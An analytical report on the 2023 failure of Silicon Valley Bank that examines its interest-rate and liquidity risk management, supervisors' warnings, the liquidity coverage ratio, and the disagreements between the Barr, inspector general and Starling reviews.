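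Like many forecasters, the bank's managers underestimated how far rates would rise in 2022. The Fed's policy rate rose by another 2.75 percentage points from the end of June to the end of December. Hedges are supposed to protect a bank when its forecast is wrong. The Fed's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (OIG), investigated the failure separately. Its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) called the complete removal of the hedges "a significant error" and said supervisors should have treated it as a further red flag.

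The new deposit assumption probably made this decision easier. Without the hedges, the bank's bond portfolio had a longer duration, and managers expected the longer assumed life of deposits to offset this. So besides improving a report, the assumption made a riskier balance sheet look acceptable.

The new assumption didn't help for long. As rates rose, the duration of the bonds increased further, and customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest, which shortened the duration of the deposits. Suppose that in the small bank the duration of the bonds rises to 7 and the duration of the deposits falls back to 1. A further one-point rise in rates would then reduce the value of the bonds by $4.20 and the value of the deposits owed by only 90 cents. If the bank still had $10 of EVE, it would lose 33 percent of it, more than before it changed the assumption. Silicon Valley Bank likewise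 exceeded its EVE limits again later in 2022.

### The November 2022 letter

The income forecasts also depended on how much of a rate rise the bank expected to pass on to depositors. In the example, income rises by 22 cents because the bank passes on only 20 percent. If depositors demand more and it has to pass on 60 percent, its deposits cost 54 cents more while its loans earn 40 cents more, so its income falls by 14 cents. Income falls whenever the bank passes on more than about 44 percent.

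By October 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's net interest income had grown for three quarters. That month, managers told supervisors that it would fall in the fourth quarter, although the bank's model still projected a rise.

On 15 November, the Fed and California's state regulator told the bank in the Federal Reserve's *SVB 2022 CAMELS Examination Supervisory Letter* (2022) that its interest-rate simulations "are not reliable". Supervisors use CAMELS to rate banks on six subjects, from capital to market risk. The regulators issued a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank fix a problem. In a meeting on 11 October, they had left the bank's market-risk rating at satisfactory, but they now planned to lower it to less than satisfactory. The bank failed before they issued the new rating.

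The Fed's review fairly criticised the bank for not back-testing its model (comparing old forecasts with what actually happened). However, back-testing might not have revealed the fault, since income had risen for most of the year as the model predicted. Rerunning the model with depositors demanding more interest would have been a better check, but the bank did little of this. It also modelled only cases in which short-term and long-term rates moved by the same amount, so it had no simulation of an inverted yield curve, even though its managers gave an inversion as their reason for removing the hedges.

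### Six findings on liquidity

Liquidity is a bank's ability to pay what it owes when it is due. In August 2021, soon after Silicon Valley Bank moved to the Fed's large-bank portfolio, examiners began a thorough review of how the bank managed this risk. Supervisors had given its liquidity the highest rating, "strong", as recently as May. For smaller banks, one common measure they used was the ratio of core deposits to total assets. Core deposits exclude large fixed-term deposits and money placed by brokers but include big uninsured current accounts, so Silicon Valley Bank's funding looked stable by this measure.

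The new examiners were much less impressed. They sent the bank six findings in the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG Liquidity Planning Target Supervisory Letter* of 2 November 2021, and they demanded immediate attention to the first two:

- The bank needed a plan to bring its liquidity management up to the required standard.
- Its independent risk staff and internal auditors provided too little oversight.
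- Its main stress scenario was too mild. It relied on deposit data from banks that were not comparable, and withdrawals built up over time instead of coming at once.
- The bank did not separate deposits properly by product and type of customer, so it could not tell which ones were likeliest to leave.
- Its limits on liquidity risk were too simple for a bank of its size.
- Its plan for raising cash in an emergency made unrealistic assumptions, and it had not tested its sources of cash well enough.

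The examiners' criticism of the slow scenario was especially good. Sixteen months before the run, they told the bank that its test did not cover a sudden loss of deposits.

Examiners were less critical of how the bank tested its capital. A week after the liquidity letter, they wrote in the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG Capital Planning Target Supervisory Letter* (2021) that the bank's capital planning met the Fed's guidance. In its 2022 capital review, the Federal Reserve found the bank's own scenario design generally consistent with expectations.

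The Federal Reserve's *SVBFG 2022 LFBO Horizontal Capital Review Supervisory Letter* (2022), dated 19 August, reports the results of that review. Examiners criticised the bank's loan-loss projections because the bank added the same fixed amount in normal times and under stress, which made the projections less responsive to the economy. They also found weaknesses in internal audit. In October, the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG 2022 LFBO Dynamic Rating Roll-up Letter* (2022) described the overall results as "encouraging" and noted that slower deposit growth had delayed the bank's move into stricter regulatory categories. By then the bank was losing deposits and failing its own liquidity test.

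Examiners could reasonably approve the bank's capital scenarios and reject its liquidity scenario, since they tested different things. But approval of the capital scenarios gave little assurance, because the bank's regulatory capital left out the losses on its bonds in every scenario.

### The failed liquidity tests

The bank built a new internal liquidity stress test in response to the findings. In such a test, a bank projects how much cash would leave under stress and compares that with the liquid assets it could use to cover the outflow. From July 2022, the Fed's rules required Silicon Valley Bank to run the test every quarter, for periods from one night to a year, and to hold enough liquid assets to cover the first 30 days of stress.

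The bank failed its own test repeatedly from that month on. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short over 30 days, and at the end of September it was about $23 billion short over 90 days.

Managers described the 30-day shortfall as "operational", meaning that the bank had not made the arrangements it needed to turn enough of its bonds into cash within 30 days, and supervisors accepted the description. They saw the 90-day shortfall as a real lack of liquidity. In its review, the Fed concluded that the 30-day shortfall breached its rules and should have led to an order to raise more liquidity immediately.

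In the *SVBFG and SVB 2021 Supervisory Ratings Letter*, sent on 17 August 2022, Federal Reserve examiners described the bank's buffer as sufficient, even under stress. But they lowered its liquidity rating from strong to satisfactory because of the findings from the year before.

The bank took some useful steps. It borrowed more from its Federal Home Loan Bank, one of a group of government-sponsored institutions that lend to banks against collateral, and tried to expand its access to repurchase agreements, or repos, which are short-term loans secured by bonds.

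In October 2022 the bank also changed two assumptions in the test. It assumed that customers would draw less on their unused credit lines, which reduced its projected 30-day liquidity needs by about $8 billion, and that it would need less cash to cover payments during the day, which reduced them by about $5 billion. Together the reductions equaled nearly three-quarters of the August shortfall.

The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers made these changes, and some of the old assumptions may have been too cautious. But both changes helped the bank, which was badly failing the test at the time. The Fed compared them with the deposit assumption of April 2022, because in both cases managers adjusted the model when they should have reduced the risk.

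The new test largely kept the flaw that examiners had found in 2021, because it assumed that a large part of the withdrawals would come after the first 30 days. Suppose a bank has $20 in cash and expects to lose $40 of deposits over 90 days. It passes the 30-day test if it assumes that $15 leaves in the first month, but fails if it assumes $25.

Supervisors began to examine this assumption in January 2023, in a review they had announced in the Federal Reserve's *SVBFG 2023 LFBO Horizontal Liquidity Review Entry Letter* (2022). Moving the later withdrawals into the first 30 days added as much as $27 billion to the bank's projected outflows, more than the shortfall in August. The review team's preliminary view was that the bank had not justified the timing it assumed. The team was still working when customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

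People interviewed by the Federal Reserve OIG said the bank was confident because its managers thought loyalty would keep customers from leaving. That may have been true of many customers in ordinary times, but a company with most of its cash in one uninsured account can withdraw the money even if it likes its bank.

### Unready to borrow

In July 2022 Silicon Valley Bank drew up a plan to fix the shortfall, partly by making it easier to borrow against its bonds. It intended to find more repo lenders, join a clearing house for repos and sign up for the Fed's Standing Repurchase Agreement facility, which lends cash against government-backed bonds.

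By March 2023 the bank had not finished this work or signed up for the Fed's facility. It had placed little collateral at the discount window. Other bonds were held by its custody bank or the Federal Home Loan Bank, and it could not move them to the Fed quickly. The examiners had criticised the bank in November 2021 for its lack of testing.

Better preparation would have given the bank more cash on 9 March, but probably not enough. Actual and expected withdrawals on 9 and 10 March came to more than $140 billion, while the bank's bonds had a total market value of about $102 billion at the end of 2022. The bank had already pledged some of those bonds, and lenders normally advance less than the full value of collateral. To pay everyone, the bank would also have had to borrow heavily against its loans, which lenders take longer to value than government-backed bonds.

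### The liquidity coverage ratio

The liquidity coverage ratio (LCR) is a standard 30-day test. Regulators set the assumptions, so a bank cannot improve its result by choosing gentler ones:

**LCR = high-quality liquid assets ÷ projected net cash outflows over 30 days**

A bank subject to the full rule needs a ratio of at least 100 percent. Silicon Valley Bank did not have to meet it, because the 2019 rules exempted most Category IV banks. Some Category IV banks face a reduced version that counts only 70 percent of projected outflows.

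The Federal Reserve used the bank's monthly data to estimate what both ratios would have been. The table also shows the full ratio divided by 0.7.

| Percent | Full LCR | Full LCR ÷ 0.7 | Reduced LCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 99.3 | 141.9 | 102.1 |
| June 2022 | 89.5 | 127.9 | 101.8 |
| September 2022 | 73.2 | 104.6 | 102.5 |
| December 2022 | 90.8 | 129.7 | 103.1 |
| February 2023 | 82.6 | 118.0 | 102.5 |

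In every month from March 2022 to February 2023, the bank would have met the reduced requirement but missed the full one. But its reduced ratio is well below what the 70 percent adjustment alone would give, so the reduced calculation must count fewer liquid assets as well as lower outflows.

The Fed's review does not explain the difference. The likely reason is that the LCR rule limits how much of a subsidiary's liquid assets a holding company may count. The limit is the subsidiary's own projected outflows plus any amount it could freely transfer to the holding company. Nearly all of the group's assets were in the bank, so cutting the bank's projected outflows to 70 percent would also cut the liquid assets the group could count, and the ratio would stay just above 100 percent.

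In February, the bank was about $14 billion short of the full requirement, which implies projected outflows of about $80 billion and liquid assets of about $66 billion. Under the reduced requirement, the outflows fall to about $56 billion. A ratio of 102.5 percent then means that the group could count only about $58 billion of liquid assets, about $9 billion less than under the full requirement.

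If this explanation is right, the reduced ratio was almost useless as a warning for this bank. It stayed between 101.8 and 103.1 percent for a year, and rose slightly between August and September 2022 while the full ratio fell from 84 to 73 percent. Supervisors still treated the bank's estimated coverage under the reduced requirement as one reason to be comfortable with its liquidity.

The full rule would have forced the bank to hold $14 billion more in liquid assets, only about a third of what customers withdrew on 9 March. Even if the bank had held the required $80 billion and could have turned every bond into cash at once, it could have paid that day's withdrawals but not the further $100 billion it expected to lose the next day.

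The projected outflows were too low because the rule did not assume a run this large or this fast. They equalled less than half of the bank's deposits, whereas in the run the bank expected to lose about 85 percent in two days. The rule also adds up cash flows over 30 days, which leaves time to sell bonds, arrange loans or raise capital. Silicon Valley Bank had until the end of the weekend at most, and it failed before the weekend began.

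The rule might have helped in other ways. A bank subject to it must be able to turn its liquid assets into cash and must test this periodically, which Silicon Valley Bank had failed to do. It would also have had to publish its ratio every quarter. A ratio of 73 percent in September 2022 could have pushed managers to act, though publishing it could also have frightened depositors. More likely, as the Fed acknowledges, the bank would have managed its balance sheet differently to avoid publishing such a low ratio.

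However, extra liquid assets would not have removed the reason for the run. In his cover letter to the Federal Reserve's (2023) review, Michael Barr described the run as the immediate cause of the failure and concern about the bank's solvency as the underlying cause. The LCR measures whether a bank can pay departing customers, but does not directly account for whether losses on long-term bonds have given them a reason to leave.

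Regulators could assume a faster and larger run, but a bank that had to survive a run like this one would need to keep most of its deposits in cash or in assets it could pledge immediately, leaving little for ordinary lending. Regulators would restrict lending less if they assumed larger outflows only for banks with concentrated, uninsured deposits like Silicon Valley Bank's. Examiners took a step in this direction in a November 2021 finding, when they asked the bank to distinguish between types of customer.

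## What the official reviews blame and where they disagree

Investigators broadly agree that Silicon Valley Bank's managers ran it badly and that its supervisors reacted too slowly, but they disagree about why the supervisors were slow. Michael Barr, the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision when the bank failed, partly blamed the lighter rules of 2018 and 2019 and the softer approach to supervision that came with them. His successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another review from a consulting firm, which rejected that explanation and blamed a culture in which staff feared making mistakes.

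If the lighter rules were at fault, the current plan to raise the size thresholds would repeat the mistake. If they were not, the Fed mainly needs to change how its examiners work.

### The Fed's own review

Barr's team began on 13 March 2023, the Monday after the failure, and published its review on 28 April. Along with it, the Fed released more than two dozen documents it normally keeps confidential, including supervisory letters and examination results. Much of what outsiders know about the bank's own tests comes from these documents.

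The Federal Reserve (2023) summed up the review in four takeaways:

- The bank's board and managers failed to manage its risks.
- Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew.
- When supervisors did find weaknesses, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly.
- The Fed's tailoring of its rules after the 2018 Act, together with a shift in supervisory policy, lowered standards, added complexity and encouraged a less assertive approach.

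Barr blamed the bank first, calling its failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in his cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review. Executive pay is one of the clearer examples. According to the Federal Reserve, senior executives' bonuses depended on profits and shareholder returns, with little or no link to how well they managed risk. In 2021, several executives missed their goal of building a risk-management programme fit for a large bank, but this did not affect their bonuses. The board's pay committee had decided against cuts because it feared that executives, who already earned less than their peers, would leave. The group paid several executives and staff their 2022 bonuses on 10 March 2023, the day the bank failed.

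The third takeaway is based on the 31 supervisory warnings that were still open when the bank failed, three times the average for its peers. So examiners had criticised the bank a great deal, but with little effect.

The fourth takeaway is the controversial one. Staff told Barr's team that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more proof before criticising one. The team found no formal policy that required this, and staff had instead picked it up from internal discussions and colleagues' behaviour. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog thought these were the review's most interesting conclusions and also its "most nebulous". They are hard to verify because a change in attitude leaves few records and nobody can know what would have happened in 2021 with bolder examiners.

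American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argued that Barr should have blamed inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises, not the 2018 reform. The rate rises were necessary for the failure, since without them the bonds would have kept their value. But every American bank faced the same rise in rates and very few failed, so the rate rises do not explain what was different about Silicon Valley Bank or its supervision.

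In the review's preface, the Federal Reserve (2023) cautioned that the team had the benefit of hindsight and worked in a compressed time frame, and that longer work might lead to different conclusions. Barr also had a personal stake, because he had been in charge of supervision since July 2022 and the period under review included his first eight months. However, Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, endorsed Barr's recommendations even though he had voted for the 2019 tailoring rule.

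Another complaint concerns a conflict of interest. Greg Becker, the bank's chief executive, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised the bank. Aaron Klein of the Brookings Institution said in American Banker's *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* that Barr's review had failed to mention this, but the review does mention it in a passage on the bank's applications to invest abroad. Because of Becker's seat, officials in Washington had to decide those applications instead of San Francisco. The passage covers only who decided them, not whether Becker's position made his supervisors more deferential.

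### The inspector general and the GAO

The Fed's inspector general had more time than Barr and a narrower task. The law requires a review whenever a bank failure costs the federal deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, and this one cost an estimated $16.1 billion. The inspector general examined supervision of the bank from January 2018 to March 2023 and published three findings in September 2023.

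The inspector general gave four reasons why the regional team did not adapt its approach as the bank grew: the revised framework that followed the 2018 Act and the 2019 rule, too few examiners and hours, a lack of experience with large and complex banks, and a pause in examinations during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The inspector general also found that the Fed had handled the bank's move to the large-bank portfolio badly. The Fed staffed the new team late, and the old and new teams did not work well together. The inspector general concluded that examiners should have looked much more closely at how rising rates were affecting the bank's HTM bonds. Large-bank supervisors tended to focus on risk management and its processes, and the inspector general recommended that they also give proper weight to financial indicators.

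In the inspector general's account, the lighter rules are one of four reasons behind one of three findings, a much smaller role than Barr gave them. But the inspector general was writing about supervision and did not try to estimate what tougher capital or liquidity rules would have done.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published a preliminary review of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank on the same day as Barr's review. It found that supervisors had identified problems at both banks in the preceding years, but the banks had been slow to fix them and supervisors had not escalated their response in time.

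Signature is a useful comparison because its main federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), not the Fed. The Fed's leaders did not set expectations for FDIC examiners, and most of the enhanced standards had never applied to Signature. If Signature's supervisors were also slow, a change of attitude inside the Fed cannot fully explain the slow supervision.

The California DFPI, the state regulator that examined Silicon Valley Bank jointly with the Fed, also reviewed its own work. It reported in May 2023 that the bank had been slow to correct the deficiencies regulators identified (California DFPI, 2023). This is weaker evidence than the Signature case because the DFPI and the Fed wrote joint reports and probably influenced each other.

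A later investigation by the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2025) reported that KPMG, the bank's auditor, signed a "comfort letter" with outdated financial data for the emergency share sale, hours before the run. A comfort letter gives the banks selling new shares some assurance about the issuer's figures. If so, KPMG made a mistake at a very bad moment, but the bonds had already lost value and the depositors were already uninsured.

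### The review that Bowman commissioned

Bowman called for an independent review in June 2023 and promised one at her confirmation hearing in 2025. In early 2026 the Fed hired Starling Trust Sciences, a firm that applies behavioural science to risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* justified the new review by noting that internal staff had carried out the previous one quickly and with a limited scope. This criticism is fair, and Barr's team had admitted that it worked quickly.

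Bowman announced the initial findings in London on 18 September 2026. According to The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, she listed three vulnerabilities that together brought the bank down: unrealised losses larger than the bank's capital, deposits prone to run, and a lack of readiness to borrow from the discount window. Supervisors had identified these vulnerabilities, or should have, by March 2022, a year before the failure, but they did not act promptly or decisively.

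Starling attributed the delay to a long-standing culture of risk aversion. Yeni Safak's *Fed vice chair blames 'culture of risk aversion' for SVB collapse* reports that examiners thought it safer to do nothing than risk a wrong decision. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide.

Waiting makes sense for an individual examiner. If she orders a healthy bank to raise capital, the bank will complain to her superiors, and she will be personally blamed for the mistake. If she waits and the bank fails, she shares the blame with dozens of colleagues who also waited. Most weak banks don't fail in a given year, so waiting usually turns out well for her.

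Starling also found that the delays were not caused by the 2018 changes or by any directive from Randal Quarles, who was Vice Chair for Supervision until October 2021. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) notes that Quarles left before the vulnerabilities became most apparent.

The Fed did not publish the full report with the speech. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) described the preliminary findings as an assessment of the three earlier government reviews. Starling's disagreement with Barr in September was therefore mostly about how to interpret evidence available since 2023.

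A second, interim report on 30 November added new evidence, and two more reports are to follow. Starling based the interim report on interviews with 16 employees of the San Francisco Fed, including several from the team set up in 2021 to oversee the bank. McMurray quotes some of these employees in *Did "inadequate talent" lead to the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank?* One said the bank had "inadequate talent or expertise" in its second line, the independent staff who check the risks that business units take. Another had heard that perhaps one person in the second line covered the risks from outside suppliers. A third, who worked on the 2021 liquidity review, recalled finding weaknesses in every area the team examined.

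The supervisors' accounts are credible on this point because the same team criticised the bank's risk staff and auditors in its letter of November 2021, when nobody knew that the bank would fail. The interviews themselves took place more than three years after the failure, and supervisors have an interest in stressing how bad the bank was. But the accounts also make the supervisors look worse, since the more obvious the bank's weaknesses were, the harder it is to excuse sixteen months without forceful action.

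### Objections to Starling's independence

Some critics had dismissed the review before it produced anything. Dennis Kelleher, head of Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told American Banker that Bowman had already announced the report's conclusions in speeches. Graham Steele, a Treasury official under President Biden, said the causes of the failure had been reasonably clear for some time, and he suspected that the Fed was reexamining it to rewrite history.

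Bowman had made up her mind on the main point. Schroeder (2026), in *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*, reported that in March 2026, just after hiring Starling, she said on television that the episode was "really a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management". She had also complained repeatedly that issues unrelated to material financial risks had "distracted" supervisors.

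She also has a stake in the answer. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee notes that she voted for the deregulation that earlier reviews had blamed, and raises the concern that the new review would shift the blame elsewhere. Quarles, the other person with the most to gain from Starling's conclusion, has done work for the firm. Another letter, published in June 2026, argued that Quarles had set out to change the Fed's supervisory culture and that Barr's review had confirmed the effect (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

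The following month, a third letter, sent to the Fed's inspector general, argued that another review might count as government waste because at least three already existed (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). It cited reports that Starling had asked for two extensions and was trying to renegotiate its contract. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's top Democrat, called for an independent investigation of the decision to hire the firm.

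Stephen Scott, who founded and runs Starling, replied in American Banker that his focus was "on facts, not politics, and on problems, not people". He accepted that the existing reports overlapped a lot, but thought their conclusions were too general to be useful. He said that blaming poor governance and weak supervision was like saying that a patient died from a lack of health. He also wanted to hear from people the earlier reviews had left out, and had already interviewed several of the bank's independent directors. Between two and nine people declined to take part, all of them former Fed employees.

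The firm's record is more mixed than its critics suggest. In May 2023, *Could the Fed Have Avoided SVB's Collapse?*, published in the firm's own Starling Insights, relayed media reports that senior Fed officials had discouraged examiners from looking into problems at mid-sized banks. The firm now rejects a similar claim. Although the article only repeated what others had reported, a firm determined to protect Quarles would probably not have published it.

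None of this settles whether Starling is right. Each review began under an official with a conflict of interest, which is a reason to check the evidence but not to assume the conclusions are wrong. Barr made checking easier by publishing the supervisory letters. Starling also helped by issuing its second report as a draft for public comment, but in September Bowman announced the finding about the 2018 changes without the full report to support it.

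### What supervisors knew, and when

Both reviews depend on what supervisors knew. The table lists the main warnings, the first from the inspector general's report and the others from the documents and chapters of the Fed's review.

| Date | Warning |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Federal and state examiners write that the bank's funding is concentrated and could be volatile at short notice |
| November 2021 | The new large-bank team sends the bank six findings on liquidity |
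| Late 2021 | A surveillance report notes that the bank is in breach of its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk |
| First half of 2022 | A San Francisco Fed report rates the bank high-risk on its deposits and medium-risk on unrealised losses |
| June 2022 | A special report lists the bank among those with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital |
| September and October 2022 | Senior supervisors from across the Fed hear presentations on banks' unrealised losses |
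| End of 2022 | The Fed's internal risk report promotes interest rates and inflation from its "watch list" to its "top risks"; the bank starts to fail the San Francisco Fed's liquidity screen |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Fed's Board and use the bank as an example |

The last of these, a briefing called "Impact of Rising Rates on Certain Banks and Supervisory Approach", is the most awkward for the Fed. Twenty-three days before the run began, staff told the Board, the Fed's governing body in Washington, that banks with large unrealised losses "face significant safety and soundness risks". They said that Silicon Valley Bank was using its plan for raising cash in an emergency, and that supervisors intended to lower its market-risk rating. The next steps they described included training for Fed staff, an information session for banks and some articles.

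The Fed as a whole therefore had enough information, but the record shows that nobody there grasped how bad the situation was. In January 2023, the managers of the large-bank portfolio thought that the bank's liquidity rating might go either up or down, depending on what its deposits did. The Federal Reserve concluded that its analysts had identified the risks from rates, bond losses and liquidity and reported them to their superiors, but had not considered that deposits might leave very fast. Staff knew about the bond losses and the uninsured deposits but treated them as two separate, moderate problems. A bank can survive either one for a long time, but the combination caused Silicon Valley Bank to fail.

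Examiners also seem to have made little use of the surveillance reports. The inspector general recommended that the Fed remind examination teams what those reports are for.

Starling's date of March 2022 needs some care for the same reason. The Fed only began raising rates that month, so much of the fall in the value of the bank's bonds was still to come. Supervisors could have known then that the bank owned a huge amount of long-dated bonds, that its deposits were uninsured and that it had not prepared to borrow in an emergency, but not that its losses would exceed its capital. "Knew or should have known" also covers two different failures, since some staff understood the danger and others had the figures and missed it. Staff who were afraid to act need protection from the consequences of being wrong, while those who didn't see the danger need better analysis, such as an estimate of what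 the bank would lose if rates rose by another two points.

### Did the lighter rules slow the supervisors down?

The rule changes of 2018 and 2019 removed requirements on stress tests, capital and liquidity, but it is less clear whether those requirements would have changed the bank's behaviour. The group would probably have passed the stress tests, and its capital ratio would still have looked comfortable after counting losses on available-for-sale securities. The full liquidity coverage ratio might have mattered more, because managers would have had to explain a large shortfall in public. The case against the lighter rules is therefore stronger for liquidity than for stress testing, although stress testing has attracted more attention.

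The lighter rules also affected who supervised the bank. After the 2018 Act, the Fed's programme for large banks started at $100 billion in assets instead of $50 billion, so Silicon Valley Bank stayed with the regional team until 2021. Under the old threshold, the large-bank team, which was quick to find serious faults, might have taken over about three years earlier. The bank would then have had roughly a third of the assets and, going by the inspector general's figures, closer to $15 billion of held-to-maturity bonds than the $98 billion it held at the end of 2021.

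Starling's conclusion does not really address this. The firm set out to explain why supervisors delayed once they knew, or should have known, about the vulnerabilities, and it dates that knowledge to March 2022. By then the bank had tripled in size and bought the bonds. Even if the lighter rules had no effect on how examiners behaved in 2022, they could still have helped the bank reach that point with so little scrutiny. Starling's explanation of the delay is therefore compatible with Barr's account of the years before it.

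The reviews disagree more sharply about examiners' attitudes. Barr's team heard that examiners had become more hesitant after 2018 because they felt pressure to prove their case, while Starling found that the hesitation was long-standing. These explanations are hard to separate through interviews. For example, an examiner might be 60 percent sure that a bank has a serious problem, and become 10 points surer with each quarter of evidence. On her own, she would act at 70 percent, after one quarter. If her colleagues dislike mistakes, she waits until she is 80 percent sure, which takes two quarters. If her superiors then ask for more proof, she waits for 90 percent, which takes three. The culture and the policy have each added a quarter. Years later, she would tell either investigator that she had not wanted to act until she was sure, which fits both explanations.

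Evidence from outside the Fed mostly supports Starling. Signature's supervisors, at another agency, were also slow. Rosengren and Comati (June 2026) found that the problem is long-standing and that supervisors tend to punish banks only after losses appear. If supervisors were already hesitant before 2018, Quarles cannot have caused their hesitation.

Quarles could still have made the problem worse. Barr's team reported no formal policy, so Starling's finding that Quarles gave no directive does not contradict their account. His departure in October 2021 does not prove much either, because staff who have learned over four years to expect resistance from above will not forget it in five months. His post then stayed vacant until July 2022, which may have added to the confusion over who could make decisions.

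The table compares the reviews on the disputed points.

| Question | Barr's review | Inspector general | Starling's initial findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did supervisors act too slowly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What was the main reason? | They underestimated the problems and did not press the bank hard enough | They did not adapt to its growth, handed it over badly and paid too little attention to its bonds | They feared being wrong and were unsure who could decide |
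| Did the lighter rules matter? | Yes, they impeded supervision | They were one of four reasons why the regional team did not adapt | They did not cause the delays |
| Did the Fed's leaders tell examiners to go easy? | There was no formal policy, but staff felt pressure | Not among its findings | Quarles gave no such directive |

The reviews directly contradict each other only in the third row, and they disagree less when each period is considered separately. The lighter rules probably mattered most between 2018 and 2021, when they left a fast-growing bank with a small supervisory team. They explain less about 2022, when an experienced team had found many of the bank's faults but still did not force it to fix them.

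### Social media and the speed of the run

Barr suggested that social media, a tightly connected group of depositors and instant digital withdrawals might together have changed how fast bank runs happen. The consulting firm Charles River Associates, in its analysis for Starling's review, disagreed about social media. It found that social media did not trigger the run and found no evidence that it sped the run up. About 96 percent of the social media discussion of the run came after the bank's failure had become inevitable.

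Most people who posted about the run did so after it had happened, which is good evidence against the popular view that a panic on Twitter destroyed the bank.

It is weaker evidence against Barr's suggestion. A few early messages can matter more than thousands of late ones if the right people read them. An investor with stakes in fifty start-ups might move billions of dollars with one warning, probably sent by email or in a private group chat, which a count of public posts would miss. The 96 percent figure also depends on when the failure became inevitable. An earlier cut-off puts more of the posts after it and makes social media look less important.

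Barr's other two factors were that the bank's depositors knew one another and that they could move their money in minutes from a phone or laptop. These could produce a very fast run even if nobody had posted anything on social media. The distinction matters for liquidity rules because, if public posts had driven the run, regulators would need to assume faster withdrawals at every bank people talk about online, not only at banks with a few large, connected customers.

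### Acting before the losses appear

Rosengren and Comati argue that supervisors usually wait for losses. If so, the law is part of the reason. Since 1991, American regulators have had to take set steps against a bank when its capital falls below fixed levels. But capital tends to fall late in a bank's decline, and in 2011 the GAO recommended that regulators consider other triggers. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital ratio stayed near 12 percent to the end of 2022, so the law never required regulators to act. Earlier action would have depended on an examiner's judgement and her willingness to defend it against a bank that was reporting record profits as late as the end of 2021.

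Under Bowman's remedy, the Fed has told examiners to concentrate on significant threats and now requires examination teams to report unresolved concerns directly to senior supervisors each month. In testimony released on 30 November, she linked the review to a broader restructuring of supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026).

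Before Starling's review, a witness had already argued that supervisors should focus on material risks, in testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) two months after the failure. The inspector general's third finding also supports this idea, because examiners spent too much time on procedures and too little on the bank's bonds. Barr took the 31 open warnings as evidence that supervisors failed to enforce their demands, but the warnings fit this account equally well, since a bank with 31 things to fix may lose sight of the two or three that could cause it to fail.

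Criticism of supervisors for focusing on procedures can go too far, because some of the best early warnings were about procedures. In November 2021, when the bank was highly profitable and its bonds had lost very little, examiners told it that its liquidity scenario was too mild and that it had not tested its sources of cash. These seemed to be problems with paperwork until rates rose and deposits began to leave. A supervisor who waits for a risk to become material in the accounts will often act too late to prevent the loss.

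The supervisory stress test reduces this dependence on individual courage, because it can raise a bank's capital requirement without an examiner having to confront the bank. But it does this only for losses that the scenario and the capital rules include. For other losses, including those from rising interest rates, the Fed still needs someone to act on a warning. The monthly reports should make it easier for examiners to raise concerns. But in 2022 and early 2023, the warnings reached senior supervisors and then the Board, and those officials did not act in time either.

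## Exploratory scenarios and reverse stress tests

A stress test with one scenario reveals little about how a bank would fare in another. Since 2023 the Fed has tried to address this with exploratory scenarios, which it runs for information only. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, Michael Barr also proposed reverse stress tests, as Quartz (2023) reported. A reverse stress test starts from a bank's failure and works backward to the most plausible shock that would cause it.

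### The Fed's exploratory scenarios

In 2023 the Fed tested the eight largest American banks against an additional market shock, in which interest rates, commodity prices and the dollar all rose, inflation expectations were high, and the recession was milder than in the main scenario. A market shock applies to a bank's trading positions, not to the long-term bonds and deposits that brought Silicon Valley Bank down, so the scenario resembled that bank's situation mostly in that interest rates rose. Quartz nevertheless compared the two and reported that the eight banks were protected against the conditions that sank Silicon Valley Bank.

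The 2024 exercise came closer. The Federal Reserve's *Purpose of an Exploratory Analysis* (2024) describes two versions of a funding stress for all 31 banks in that year's test, both with rising interest rates and high inflation. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent and inflation at 6 percent in the severe version, compared with 6.7 and 5.3 percent in the moderate one. At the start of each, 20 percent of every bank's noninterest-bearing deposits became time deposits, which customers leave for a fixed period in return for a rate closer to the market's. Customers had already been making this shift over the previous two years, when noninterest-bearing deposits at these banks fell by 22 percent and time deposits more than doubled.

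The banks' combined CET1 ratio fell by 2.7 percentage points to 10.0 percent in the severe version and by 1.1 points to 11.6 percent in the moderate one. The Fed concluded that large banks could generally withstand such a shock, because higher rates added more to their interest income than the deposit shift took away. Falling bond prices had only a small effect, probably in part because losses on HTM bonds do not count in the ratio.

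Silicon Valley Bank might well have survived this scenario too. The Fed estimated that the deposit shift lowered the tested banks' capital ratios by 2 to 2.5 percentage points. Silicon Valley Bank relied heavily on deposits that paid no interest, so its ratio might have fallen further. A drop of 5 points, twice the top of that range, would have taken it from 12.1 to about 7 percent before any loan losses or other income, still above the 4.5 percent minimum. In this scenario, depositors demand more interest but none leave, and the Fed again assumed that each bank's balance sheet stayed the same size.

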